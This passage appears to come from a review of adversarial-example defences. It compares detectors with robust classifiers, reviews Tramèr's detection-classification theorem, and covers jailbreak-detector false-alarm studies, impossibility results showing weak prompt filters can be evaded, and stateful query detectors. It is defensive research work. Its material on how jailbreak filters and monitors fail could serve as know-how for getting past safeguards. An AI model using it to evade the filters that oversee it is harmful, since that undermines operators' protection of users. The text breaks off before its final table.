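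Other papers define false alarms in ways that leave out some of the clean inputs a detector flags. Kantaros and colleagues count a clean image as a "positive" if the classifier mislabels it, so the false positive rate (FPR) excludes it, as it did in the tests of the GAN-based detector. Their ImageNet classifier was 73.4% accurate, so the FPR excludes more than a quarter of clean images.

VisionGuard also uses the threshold that comes closest to perfect detection, which can mean many false alarms. Its AUROC was 91.9% for one version of the CW attack on ImageNet. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, this threshold would reject about 16% of the clean images that the classifier gets right. The share of clean images answered correctly would fall from 73.4% to about 62%, a bigger loss than hardening causes on average on ImageNet.

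An operator can reduce a detector's false alarms by raising its threshold. If only 1% of clean images trigger an alarm, the loss in clean accuracy is at most one percentage point, but the detector will miss more attacks. Changing a hardened network's clean accuracy usually requires retraining it.

### When real traffic differs from the test data

These figures assume that the detector's FPR in use matches the one its designer chose. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. Four use the model's activations or gradients, and the fifth measures perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under the model.

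The researchers set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat and WildChat collections. A detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful examples, rejected 11.6% to 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model rejected more than 5% of the prompts.

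A sample of 200 prompts gives an imprecise threshold, but sampling error explains only part of the high false positive rate. The researchers calculated that it would rarely push the rate above about 9%. MTK also gave fewer false alarms with thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat than with the Dolly thresholds, because the Dolly prompts scored as less suspicious than what real users write.

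Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The results for the language model Llama-2 on ToxicChat were as follows.

| Detector | FPR with the Dolly threshold | Attacks caught with the Dolly threshold | Attacks caught with the ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
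| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

MTK's high detection rate came partly from a threshold that also rejected nearly a quarter of harmless prompts. On another model, Llama-3, MTK with the ToxicChat threshold caught 0.2% of the SAA family of attacks, despite an AUROC of 91.8% for that family. At an FPR of 1%, none of the four detectors that read the model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average for any model, even though the attackers hadn't tried to evade the detectors.

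The stored examples matter as much as the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful examples with prompts resembling SAA attacks. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On a third model, Mistral, the same replacement did not improve detection of SAA and lowered detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

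These results concern language models, and the numbers may not apply to images, although the same problem can arise there. An operator can avoid many of the extra false alarms by setting the threshold on a sample of recent traffic and repeating this as the traffic changes. Hardened networks have no threshold that can be set wrongly, but they can also lose accuracy when real images differ from the training data.

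### Which cost matters where

Hardening a network lowers its accuracy on clean inputs all the time, but helps only when someone attacks. Compared with an ordinary classifier that has 99.5% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack, the top-ranked hardened network on RobustBench gives more correct answers overall only when attacks make up more than about 7% of inputs. With 100 attacks in a million inputs, it would get about 74 more attacked inputs right and about 58,000 more clean ones wrong. Hardening would still be worthwhile if a successful attack did at least about 800 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, which is plausible for a payment system but unlikely for a photo album.

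On the same million inputs, the CIFAR-10 verifier would reject about 55,000 clean images. Whether this is better depends on what happens after a rejection. In a hospital, a radiologist would often have looked at the rejected scan anyway, and a wrong answer could do harm, so a detector that mostly rejects the classifier's mistakes would be useful even without attacks. A moving car can skip one doubtful frame, but an altered road sign may trigger a rejection in every frame until the car has passed it, so it is worth giving up some accuracy on clean images for a network that still classifies the sign correctly.

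A study could settle much of this by building a hardened classifier and an ordinary classifier with a detector from the same network design, training set and computing budget. The researchers would set the detector's threshold on one sample of realistic traffic and test both systems on another. For every clean input, including those the classifier gets wrong, they would record whether the user received a correct answer, a wrong answer or none. They would also let the hardened classifier refuse its least confident answers, to compare the systems at the same refusal rate. Finally, they would attack both systems with full knowledge of their design and the same perturbation budget, and record the same three outcomes.

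## The sceptics' case: detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closer in difficulty than researchers usually assume. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to flag an altered input, while a hardened network has to classify it correctly. Tramèr showed that anyone with a detector that withstands every change up to a distance ε can use it to build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2. The classifier would be far too slow to use, but it would need no extra training data.

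Tramèr illustrates the point with two imaginary papers on CIFAR-10. One reports a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255. The best actual result at the time was about 79%, so reviewers would look hard for a mistake. The other reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Reviewers would probably be less suspicious of it, because no detector had withstood attacks long enough to serve as a baseline. Yet the theorem shows that the second result implies the first, if running time is ignored.

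### Building a classifier from a detector

The theorem treats the network and its detector as one system *f*, which gives each input either a label or a rejection. Let *x* be a clean image with true label *y*, and let *d* measure the distance between two images. The system fails on *x* if either of these holds:

- *f*(*x*) is not *y*, because the system mislabels or rejects the clean image
- some image within distance ε of *x* gets a label other than *y*

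Robust accuracy with detection counts the images on which the system does not fail.

Given a possibly altered image *x̂*, the new classifier works as follows.

1. Run *f* on *x̂*. If *f* gives a label, return that label.
2. If *f* rejects *x̂*, search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that *f* accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose *f* does not fail on a certain picture of a cat, and an attacker alters the picture by at most ε/2.

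1. If *f* accepts the altered picture, it must label it "cat", because the change is within ε.
2. If *f* rejects the altered picture, the search is bound to find something. The original picture is within ε/2 of the altered one, and *f* accepts it.
3. The search may find a different image *x*′ first. By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x̂*) + *d*(*x̂*, *x*′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
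4. Since *x*′ is within ε of the original and *f* accepts it, *f* must label it "cat".

The classifier is therefore correct under every change of up to ε/2 to any image on which the detector is robust up to ε. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as the detector's, because it copies every label that *f* gives to a clean image.

The problem is the size of the search in step 2. For a detector with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the classifier has to search changes of up to four levels up or down in each of the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. That allows nine values per number, or about 10^2931 images. Following the gradient, as attackers usually do, might find an accepted image much sooner, but it isn't guaranteed to.

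The argument comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither valid message. The receiver can also repair a single flip by choosing the nearest valid message, which for 010 is 000. It cannot repair two flips, since 011 is nearer to 111, so the code detects up to two errors but corrects only one. In Tramèr's analogy, the clean images are the valid messages, the attacker's change is the noise, and the slow classifier searches for a nearby message that the detector accepts.

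### Building a detector from a classifier

The theorem has a converse. From a classifier robust at ε/2, one can build a detector robust at ε. The detector labels the input with the classifier, then searches for any image within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one.

Suppose the classifier is robust on a picture of a cat at ε/2, and an attacker alters the picture by up to ε. The image halfway between the original and the altered picture is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this midpoint "cat", because it is close enough to the original. If the altered picture has any other label, the midpoint is a nearby image with a different label, and the detector rejects the input. (Tramèr states the result for any distance measure, but this step needs a midpoint to exist. It does for L2 and L∞, and for L0 apart from rounding.)

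Converting a classifier into a detector this way lowers clean accuracy. The detector accepts a clean image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's *robust* accuracy. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench would yield a detector for changes of up to 16/255 that answers 73.71% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the network itself. The difference, about 20% of clean images, consists of images that the network labels correctly but the detector rejects.

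Certified classifiers offer a practical version of this detector. They can sometimes prove that no change within a given distance alters their answer, and the system can reject any input for which the proof fails. But the proof can fail for a safe image, so false alarms become even more common. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) tested a cautious detector based on randomised smoothing, which rejects an input if the smoothed label disagrees with the network's own and the guaranteed distance is below ε. It caught 93% to 100% of attacks, but at every budget it also rejected more than 93% of clean inputs. Some of these false alarms may have occurred because ordinary pre-trained networks handle noisy copies badly.

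### Detectors and the accuracy trade-off

Any limit on what robust classifiers can achieve from the data, however long they run, now applies to detectors too. One such limit is the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in the two-class model of Tsipras and colleagues. With the numbers used earlier, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy against changes of 0.06. A detector with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy against changes of 0.12, because it would then yield a classifier that exceeds the 19% limit at 0.06.

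Tramèr writes that the detector's budget is half the classifier's, which appears to be a slip for double. In the same model, a detector can average the 10,000 non-robust features and reject any input whose average is within 0.0067 of zero. This detector has 99% clean accuracy and, against changes of 0.03, about 75% robust accuracy with detection, so the 19% limit can't hold for changes of that size.

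In this model, the option to reject inputs is useless even at 0.06. An attacked input looks exactly like a clean input of the other class whose robust feature happens to be wrong. A detector that rejected attacked inputs would also have to reject these clean ones, and its clean accuracy would fall below 99%.

Tramèr lists two other results that carry over to detection in the same way. For some tasks, robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification, and robustness to one kind of change can conflict with robustness to another. Results about computing time do not carry over. Cryptographers have built artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier is possible but infeasibly slow. A fast detector for such a task would be consistent with those results, because it would imply only that a slow robust classifier exists.

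### An audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one he worked out the robust accuracy with detection that its results implied at distance ε, then looked up the best robust accuracy of any classifier at ε/2. Papers that gave only an AUROC were no use for this, because the calculation needs error rates at a fixed threshold. Where a paper gave those rates, he used the bound

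robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + share of attacks missed + clean error rate)

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their detector missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 size of up to 4, at an FPR of at most 20%. The implied robust accuracy is therefore at least 1 − (0.20 + 0.19 + 0.05), or 56%. It may be higher, because the sum includes an image twice if the network mislabels it and the detector also rejects it.

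The table below gives the results for CIFAR-10. It includes detectors by Yin, Roth, Li and their respective colleagues, as well as several described in earlier sections. The classifier in the last column is a network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained adversarially without outside data.

| Detector | Distance and ε | Implied accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
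| Yin and colleagues | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Ma and colleagues (NIC) | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

The results of Miller and colleagues imply that their detector handles 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under all changes with an L2 distance of 2.9, equivalent to changing every number in an image by about 13/255. If so, the slow classifier built from the detector would correctly label 75% of images under all changes of up to 1.45. The best classifier anyone had trained managed 30%. Either the detector contained a large advance in robust classification that its designers never mentioned, or stronger attacks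 would get past it.

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. The exceptions were the detector by Roth and colleagues and an ImageNet detector by Jha and colleagues. The ImageNet detector implied a classifier with 30% robust accuracy, while the best known classifier reached 55%. Tramèr compares this to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's rule of thumb that a proof is suspect if its method would also prove something much stronger that its authors never discuss.

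The strangest entry is from Raghuram and colleagues, who tested their detector on MNIST's handwritten digits against changes with an L2 size of up to 8.9. Their results imply at least 74% accuracy, but 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace a 3 with a real 8, which a detector should accept and a classifier should not call a 3. The researchers used an adaptive attack, but the 74% figure shows only that it was far from the strongest one possible.

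Most of the other papers hadn't tested adaptive attacks. The most debatable step in Tramèr's audit is treating their results on fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case. Reporting that a detector catches 95% of one attack doesn't necessarily imply a claim about others. Miller and colleagues, who doubt that real attackers know the detector, could fairly answer that they never offered a worst-case guarantee. The audit would then show that their results don't support one, which is a milder criticism than saying the results are wrong.

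The margins also vary widely among the 12. The gap is 45 points for Miller and colleagues but seven for Feinman and colleagues. An ImageNet detector by Yu and colleagues is included because its results implied 7% where the best classifier had 5%, a difference that is hardly large enough to justify suspicion.

### Whether better classifiers have changed the verdict

Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr's audit, so some of the robust accuracies implied by the detectors' claims may now be achievable. The perturbation budgets in published results don't exactly match Tramèr's, but the results can often still be compared because a larger budget can only lower a network's robust accuracy.

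The detector by Lee and colleagues needs a CIFAR-10 classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and the one by Li and colleagues needs 80% at 13/255. The best network in the previous section's comparison, by Wu and colleagues, reaches 74.97% at 8/255 and must do worse at these larger perturbations, so it falls short of both requirements. NIC needs 96% at 2/255, slightly more than the 95.76% that Wu and colleagues' network achieves on unperturbed images.

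On ImageNet, by contrast, a classifier has since reached the robust accuracy that NIC's results implied. They implied a classifier with 68% robust accuracy at 1/255, when the best one had 55%. Wang, Li and colleagues' network reaches 71.0% at the larger budget of 4/255, so it must do at least as well at 1/255. The 7% implied by Yu and colleagues' detector is probably achievable by now too. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implied 76% at 5/255 in the audit, which is still above 71.0%.

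The newer figures are less conclusive for L2 distances, because RobustBench uses an L2 budget of 0.5 and the audit's budgets are larger. Feinman and colleagues' seven-point gap may well have closed. Closing Miller and colleagues' 45-point gap would take about twice the improvement at 8/255 between TRADES in 2019 and Wu and colleagues' network in 2025. No network can achieve the MNIST result with a budget of 8.9.

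So better classifiers have removed a few of the marginal cases but none of the large ones. Even for the detectors they have overtaken, the comparison favours the detector, because the classifier in Tramèr's construction needs only the data that the detector used, whereas the network by Wang, Li and colleagues trained on more than a billion images. A classifier that catches up with a detector's results removes one reason to doubt them but doesn't confirm them.

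### Certified defences

Each figure for a certified defence comes with a proof that covers every allowed change, so weak attacks can't inflate it. Certified defences are therefore a good way to check whether detection and classification differ by a factor of two.

Zhang and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255. By the converse theorem, this classifier can be turned into a slow detector that reaches 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues separately built a fast certified detector that reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255. Tramèr takes the close match as support for the view that, with current methods, a detector can handle changes about twice as large as a classifier can.

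This support is thin because it consists of two comparisons between the same pair of defences. Tramèr also concedes that the theorem means less here. Given unlimited time, anyone can certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every image within the budget, so a slow classifier with a much better certificate would not be surprising. A fast detector could therefore have beaten the 39% without implying anything remarkable. Its failure to do so may be due more to the methods of the time than to the difficulty of the task.

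The October 2026 paper on Lipschitz margins reports higher numbers. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes, and one of the paper's detectors uses this limit to certify 64% to 80% of the successful attacks within the budget. In practice it rejects nearly all of them. These are percentages of images produced by particular attacks, while the 37% is the share of clean images for which the system handles *every* allowed change, so the higher numbers don't show that detection now does better than robust classification.

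### Where the argument stops

The theorem itself is short and hard to dispute. The doubts concern what follows from it.

The first is that a slow robust classifier may be no great achievement. The theorem allows for a task that has an efficient detector but only hopelessly slow robust classifiers. A detector for that task would be useful, and there would be no reason to doubt that it worked. Tramèr's answer is that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness. Schmidt and colleagues proved that for one artificial task robust classifiers need more data, however much computing power they have. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks reach 100% robust accuracy on their *training* images but fail on new ones, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing time.

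This answer has weakened since 2022. Wu and colleagues made their networks more robust by training them for longer and by adding artificial images. If the image generator learned only from CIFAR-10's own training images, the gain from artificial images also came from computation rather than new data. But these methods use the extra computation during training. Tramèr's classifier takes no longer to train than the detector and instead runs a search for each input. It remains unclear whether such a search can improve robustness as much.

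The word "nearly" also allows for a factor of two in distance, which may matter to a defender even if it is minor to a theorist. Tramèr concludes that the option to reject does not help robustness, "or at least, not much", but his own figures suggest that it could help a lot when the maximum size of the change is fixed. The classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues has 66% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.85, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2.0, so its robust accuracy at 1.7 must lie between 10% and 30%. The converse theorem turns the same network into a detector with 66% robust accuracy at 1.7. That detector would be slow and would answer only 66% of clean images correctly, but the difference is large for someone who needs protection at 1.7.

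The theorem also doesn't apply to some attacks, because its proof needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches have no such measure. These are conspicuous stickers or printed squares that an attacker places in the scene, and researchers usually measure them by the number of adjoining pixels they cover. Suppose one patch of 25 pixels sits in the top left corner of a picture and another in the bottom right. Because they don't touch, the smallest single patch that covers both is nearly the whole picture. Adding the patches one at a time gives a total of 50 pixels, which is less than the size of the single patch needed to make both changes at once, so the third step of the proof fails. A detector for patches might therefore be much easier to build than a classifier that resists them, but Tramèr leaves this question open.

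Foreign inputs are outside the theorem for a simpler reason, which is that they have no correct label for the slow classifier to recover.

The largest restriction is that the theorem concerns the worst case, so the detector must handle every change within ε, including ones no attacker would ever find. A detector that catches 95% of the attacks people attempt, but misses some others, doesn't meet this condition and so implies nothing about classifiers. Tramèr's argument is a reason to doubt claims of robustness to all attacks, but it has little bearing on whether a detector is useful against attackers who don't know about it.

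*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) combines rejection with transduction, in which the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs, including attacked ones, before choosing a model. The paper uses Tramèr's results to show that this combination can reach a given robustness with less training data, and derives a practical defence from the theory.

### Detection and mitigation as a game

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two kinds of defence, describing each as a three-round game with no limit on the size of the attacker's change.

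1. The trainer learns a model from labelled examples and sends it to the attacker. The trainer may keep some information private.
2. The attacker studies the model and sends back a batch of inputs.
3. The defender responds. In defence by detection, the defender only accepts the batch or flags it as suspicious. In defence by mitigation, the defender also supplies answers, which need not be the original model's.

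All the parties are limited to a reasonable amount of computation, and the attacker and defender see fewer labelled examples than the trainer. A good defence meets three conditions: the model seldom errs on ordinary inputs, the defender seldom flags ordinary batches, and, whatever batch an efficient attacker sends, almost always either the defender flags it or nearly all the answers are correct. The answers come from the model in defence by detection and from the defender in defence by mitigation.

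Gluch and Goldwasser proved that, for classification, a defence by detection exists if and only if a defence by mitigation does. To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender only has to return the model's own answers along with the detector's verdict. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares the model's labels with the mitigator's and flags the batch if too many differ.

Suppose the target error rate is 1%. On an ordinary batch, the model and the mitigator will each almost always misclassify at most 2% of the inputs. Each input has only one correct label, so the two can then disagree on at most 4%, and the detector flags any batch where they disagree on more. Suppose an attacker finds a batch on which the model is wrong more than 7% of the time. If the two disagree on at most 4% of it, the mitigator must be wrong on more than 3%, and the mitigator's guarantee makes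 it very unlikely that such a batch goes unflagged.

This comparison is fast, unlike Tramèr's construction, because it needs no search. It also covers patches, because it needs no distance measure. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier is a similar practical system that checks an ordinary classifier's label with a hardened network.

The mitigator in this game may flag a batch and refuse to answer, whereas Tramèr's classifier must label every input, so the result is not a faster version of his theorem. Going from detection to mitigation is easy because the new defence refuses exactly what the old one refused. The proof gives no way to turn a rejected picture of a cat into the label "cat". The result does establish the other direction, that good mitigation for a classifier gives good detection with few extra resources.

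### A task where mitigation works and detection cannot

Comparing labels relies on each input having one correct answer. When a model writes text, there are many correct answers, and two good models will usually respond differently to the same prompt, so a detector that flagged disagreement would flag nearly everything.

This alone doesn't rule out a cleverer detector. Gluch and Goldwasser therefore built an artificial task and proved that, for this task, mitigation is possible and detection is impossible. Each input has a difficulty level. A valid answer to an input at level *k* is another input, at level *k* + √*k* or higher (rounding the root down). A model needs about *k* training examples to answer inputs at level *k*.

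Suppose the trainer uses 10,000 examples, so the model can answer inputs up to about level 10,000. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds the model its own answers, each harder than the last. After roughly 200 rounds, the attacker has an input at about level 10,100, which is too hard for the model.

Mitigation works because the attacker can't get much further than this. The defender draws √10,000 = 100 fresh examples (up to a constant factor), builds a slightly stronger model, and uses it to answer. The defender has to keep this model private, because an attacker who had it could get past it in the same way.

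Detection fails in this task because half of the ordinary inputs are encrypted. The attacker encrypts the hard input too, and no efficient detector can tell it from the other encrypted inputs. The defender can still answer it, because fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Giving the detector far more examples than the trainer had doesn't help, even if the attacker has only a few.

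The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: a special form of this encryption that lets the attacker check that the model fails, a digital signature that nobody can forge, and a short proof that reveals only that a statement is true. Cryptographers widely use or study such tools, but nobody has proved that they are secure.

The result rules out a general theorem that would turn any good mitigation for a generative model into a detector. It does not imply that detection is impossible for chatbots, and no one would meet this task in practice. Detection is harder than giving the right answer for some generative tasks, whereas the sceptics' view of classification is that the two are about equally hard.

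In Gluch and Goldwasser's setting, mitigation is impossible exactly when some attack transfers from every model trained on a given amount of data to every model trained on slightly more. In the artificial task, the attack works on all models trained on 10,000 examples but not on those trained on slightly more. It would be useful to know whether attacks on real models also fail against models trained on slightly more data. A slightly stronger model would give little protection against the many attacks that transfer readily.

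### Filters much weaker than the model they guard

Companies that run language models often use a prompt filter, a detector that rejects harmful requests before they reach the model. The filter is usually a much smaller model, to keep costs down. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this arrangement can fail completely.

They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model, and a second source of prompts that makes it produce harmful output, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart usefully better than chance. This holds whatever the filter's design or training data. The attacker needs about as little computing time as the writer of innocent prompts.

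The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can set such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a fixed, long time, even with many computers working in parallel. A quantum computer could break the first proposal, from 1996. Newer versions rely on a problem called learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is also hard for quantum computers.

The theorem shows only that some such model exists, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs behaves in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The comparison is a reasonable warning, but an operator can't use it to judge how likely the failure is in a model that nobody built to have it.

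The theorem does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that an operator who trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model, and one who didn't would need another safeguard for the filter. This objection is not decisive, because a model trained only to judge prompts may be easier to make trustworthy than one that has to carry out any request.

They also proved stronger results for cases where the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. In these cases, even a filter with more computing time than the model fails, and the proof needs only standard assumptions about encryption. A further theorem, on filters that check the model's output, shows that under a suitable definition of harm, any model has a counterpart whose output is harmful but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's output.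 The result depends heavily on that definition, which allows for harm that nobody could recognise by reading the text.

All the filters in these theorems work from outside the model. They may query it during training but cannot read its weights or activations while it runs. The theorems therefore do not cover detectors that read the activations. Such a detector can use the results of the model's own computation, so it could respond to something that only the model had enough time to compute.

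## The case for detectors as one layer of protection

Tramèr's theorem is about the worst case. People who run systems usually need to know only whether a detector prevents enough harm to justify its false alarms. It may do so even if an expert can get past it, because many bad inputs come from dirty lenses or unfamiliar objects, and many attackers are unprepared for it.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) argued for detectors as one layer of protection after studying deployed systems with millions of users. They started from the work factor, a principle of computer security. Perfect protection is usually impossible, so a small effort by the defender should force a much larger one on the attacker. They found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and the models. A system that stops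 answering after several suspicious inputs would therefore deny attackers the attempts they need.

They also recommend leaving the model unchanged and guarding it with separate defences. Other software often depends on a model's outputs, so engineers sometimes had to run an old version beside the new one for a long time before they could retire it. Engineers can replace a detector much faster. They base this advice on experience rather than measurements, and they acknowledge that the methods for keeping invalid inputs out were less robust and more improvised than the models being protected.

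### Inputs that nobody designed to deceive

In run-time monitoring, a system checks its own inputs, activations or outputs during use. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three such checks for a network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands.

1. The first compares the aircraft's position and angle with the range of approaches that the engineers designed the system for.
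2. The second measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied its pixel values are). It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.
3. The third runs after the network and compares its activations with those from correct detections.

The first check can't detect fog, because fog does not change the aircraft's position. The second check can miss a badly wrong approach, because an image from it may look ordinary. Dario and colleagues also warn that unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, since a network handles some unfamiliar images correctly and fails on some familiar ones.

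SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of one of these checks. Its detector is meant to prevent "ghost braking", when the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the system's full safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and the safety case excludes deliberate attacks.

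1. Radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds.
2. A neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian and draws a box around any it finds.
3. An autoencoder trained on normal images copies the contents of the box. If the mean squared difference between the original and the copy exceeds 0.004, the system rejects the detection.
4. A few simple rules reject impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
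5. If the detection passes, the car brakes.

The engineers first gave the autoencoder the whole image, but the road and sky contributed so much to the error that a strange object hardly changed it. Using only the box solved this. Under 10 metres, the autoencoder still couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people, so they switched it off at that range.

An independent team tested SMIRK on 158,066 images in which the object was within 80 metres.

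| | Network alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The autoencoder rejected every pyramid and other simple shape that the network had mistaken for a person. Without the autoencoder, SMIRK would have failed its requirement of at most one false detection per 1,000 images. But the autoencoder also rejected 1.8% of the correct detections. SMIRK permanently ignores an object once the autoencoder has rejected it, so a single wrong rejection can prevent the car from braking for a pedestrian.

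All 2,762 of the new misses involved pedestrians less than 50 metres away, and 2,546 were images of men. Only 203 were images of children, although children appeared only in this test set and so might have been expected to be rejected most. SMIRK still met its requirement to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, because that limit applies to the average across all of them. Anyone who adds a detector should check which harmless inputs it rejects, as well as how many.

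How well such a check works also depends on how much the foreign inputs differ from the training data. In *Data Sanity Check for Deep Learning Systems via Learnt Assertions*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2019) placed autoencoders between the layers of a network to reconstruct activations instead of pixels. An input passes only if every autoencoder's error stays within its threshold, which is two to four times its average error on the training data. When they mixed handwritten digits into pictures of clothing, the TPR was over 99% and the FPR about 2%. They also mixed brand logos, which a car is much more likely to encounter than handwritten digits, into traffic signs. In that test, the TPR fell to 93–95% and the FPR rose to 8–10%.

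A monitor can also watch the network's output. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), one such monitor caught 29 of 31 failures that a driving system gave no sign of. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, but with so few scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Attackers who can only send queries

An attacker without access to a network's weights can still send it images and read its outputs. A query-based attack changes an image slightly, checks whether the output is closer to the one the attacker wants, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Successive queries are therefore nearly identical, which is rare among unrelated photographs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes looking for this pattern with a "stateful" detector, which remembers earlier inputs.

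Their detector used a trained network to measure similarity, which was slow. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the network with fingerprints that a computer can compare quickly. The system, also called Blacklight, works as follows for a CIFAR-10 image.

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes.
2. It writes the image as a row of 3,072 numbers and takes every run of 20 neighbouring numbers, 3,053 runs in all.
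3. It turns each run into a hash, a scrambled number that nobody can feasibly convert back. The calculation includes a secret random value, so an attacker can't predict the hashes.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint and stores them.
5. If a new fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one, it flags the new query as part of an attack.

If an attacker changes one number enough to alter its rounded value, at most 20 of the 3,053 runs change. This replaces an average of about one-third of a hash in the fingerprint, so two versions of the same picture match almost perfectly, while two different photographs share few hashes or none.

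Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image datasets, and Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. Detection took two to seven queries on average for four of the attacks. The fifth, which starts from a different image and approaches its target slowly, took 19 to 48 queries to detect. Without a defense, the median attack on CIFAR-10 needed between 760 and 6,447 queries to succeed, depending on the type of attack. When the system rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false positive rate was below 0.1%.

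Rejecting queries works better here than banning accounts, because a banned attacker can open another account. The older detector cleared its memory after each detection, on the assumption that a ban would end the attack. It flagged under 2% of the attack queries on CIFAR-10, and attackers who kept going succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

Blacklight's low false positive rate was measured on collections of unrelated photographs, but a fixed security camera sends almost the same picture all day, which could cause false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) addresses this by also looking at the history of the network's answers. During an attack, the probability the network assigns to the original class tends to drift, because each query builds on the results of earlier ones. When a camera films an unchanging scene, that probability should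 only fluctuate at random.

Their detector first collects runs of similar queries. Once a run has at least 15, it takes the probability that the network gave to the first query's class, follows it through the run and applies the Ljung–Box test. This computes

*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) × Σ *r*ₖ² / (*n* − *k*)

where *n* is the number of queries and *r*ₖ is the correlation between probabilities *k* queries apart. A large *Q* is unlikely if the probabilities are unrelated to each other. The detector flags the run if the chance of such a large value is below 2.5%. Suppose *n* is 15 and we look only at neighbouring queries. A correlation of 0.6 gives a *Q* of 6.6, which would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so the detector flags the run. A correlation of 0.3 gives 1.6, which would occur about 20% of the time, and the run passes.

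The researchers mixed attack queries with 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 camera stills. The results below are averages over five attacks.
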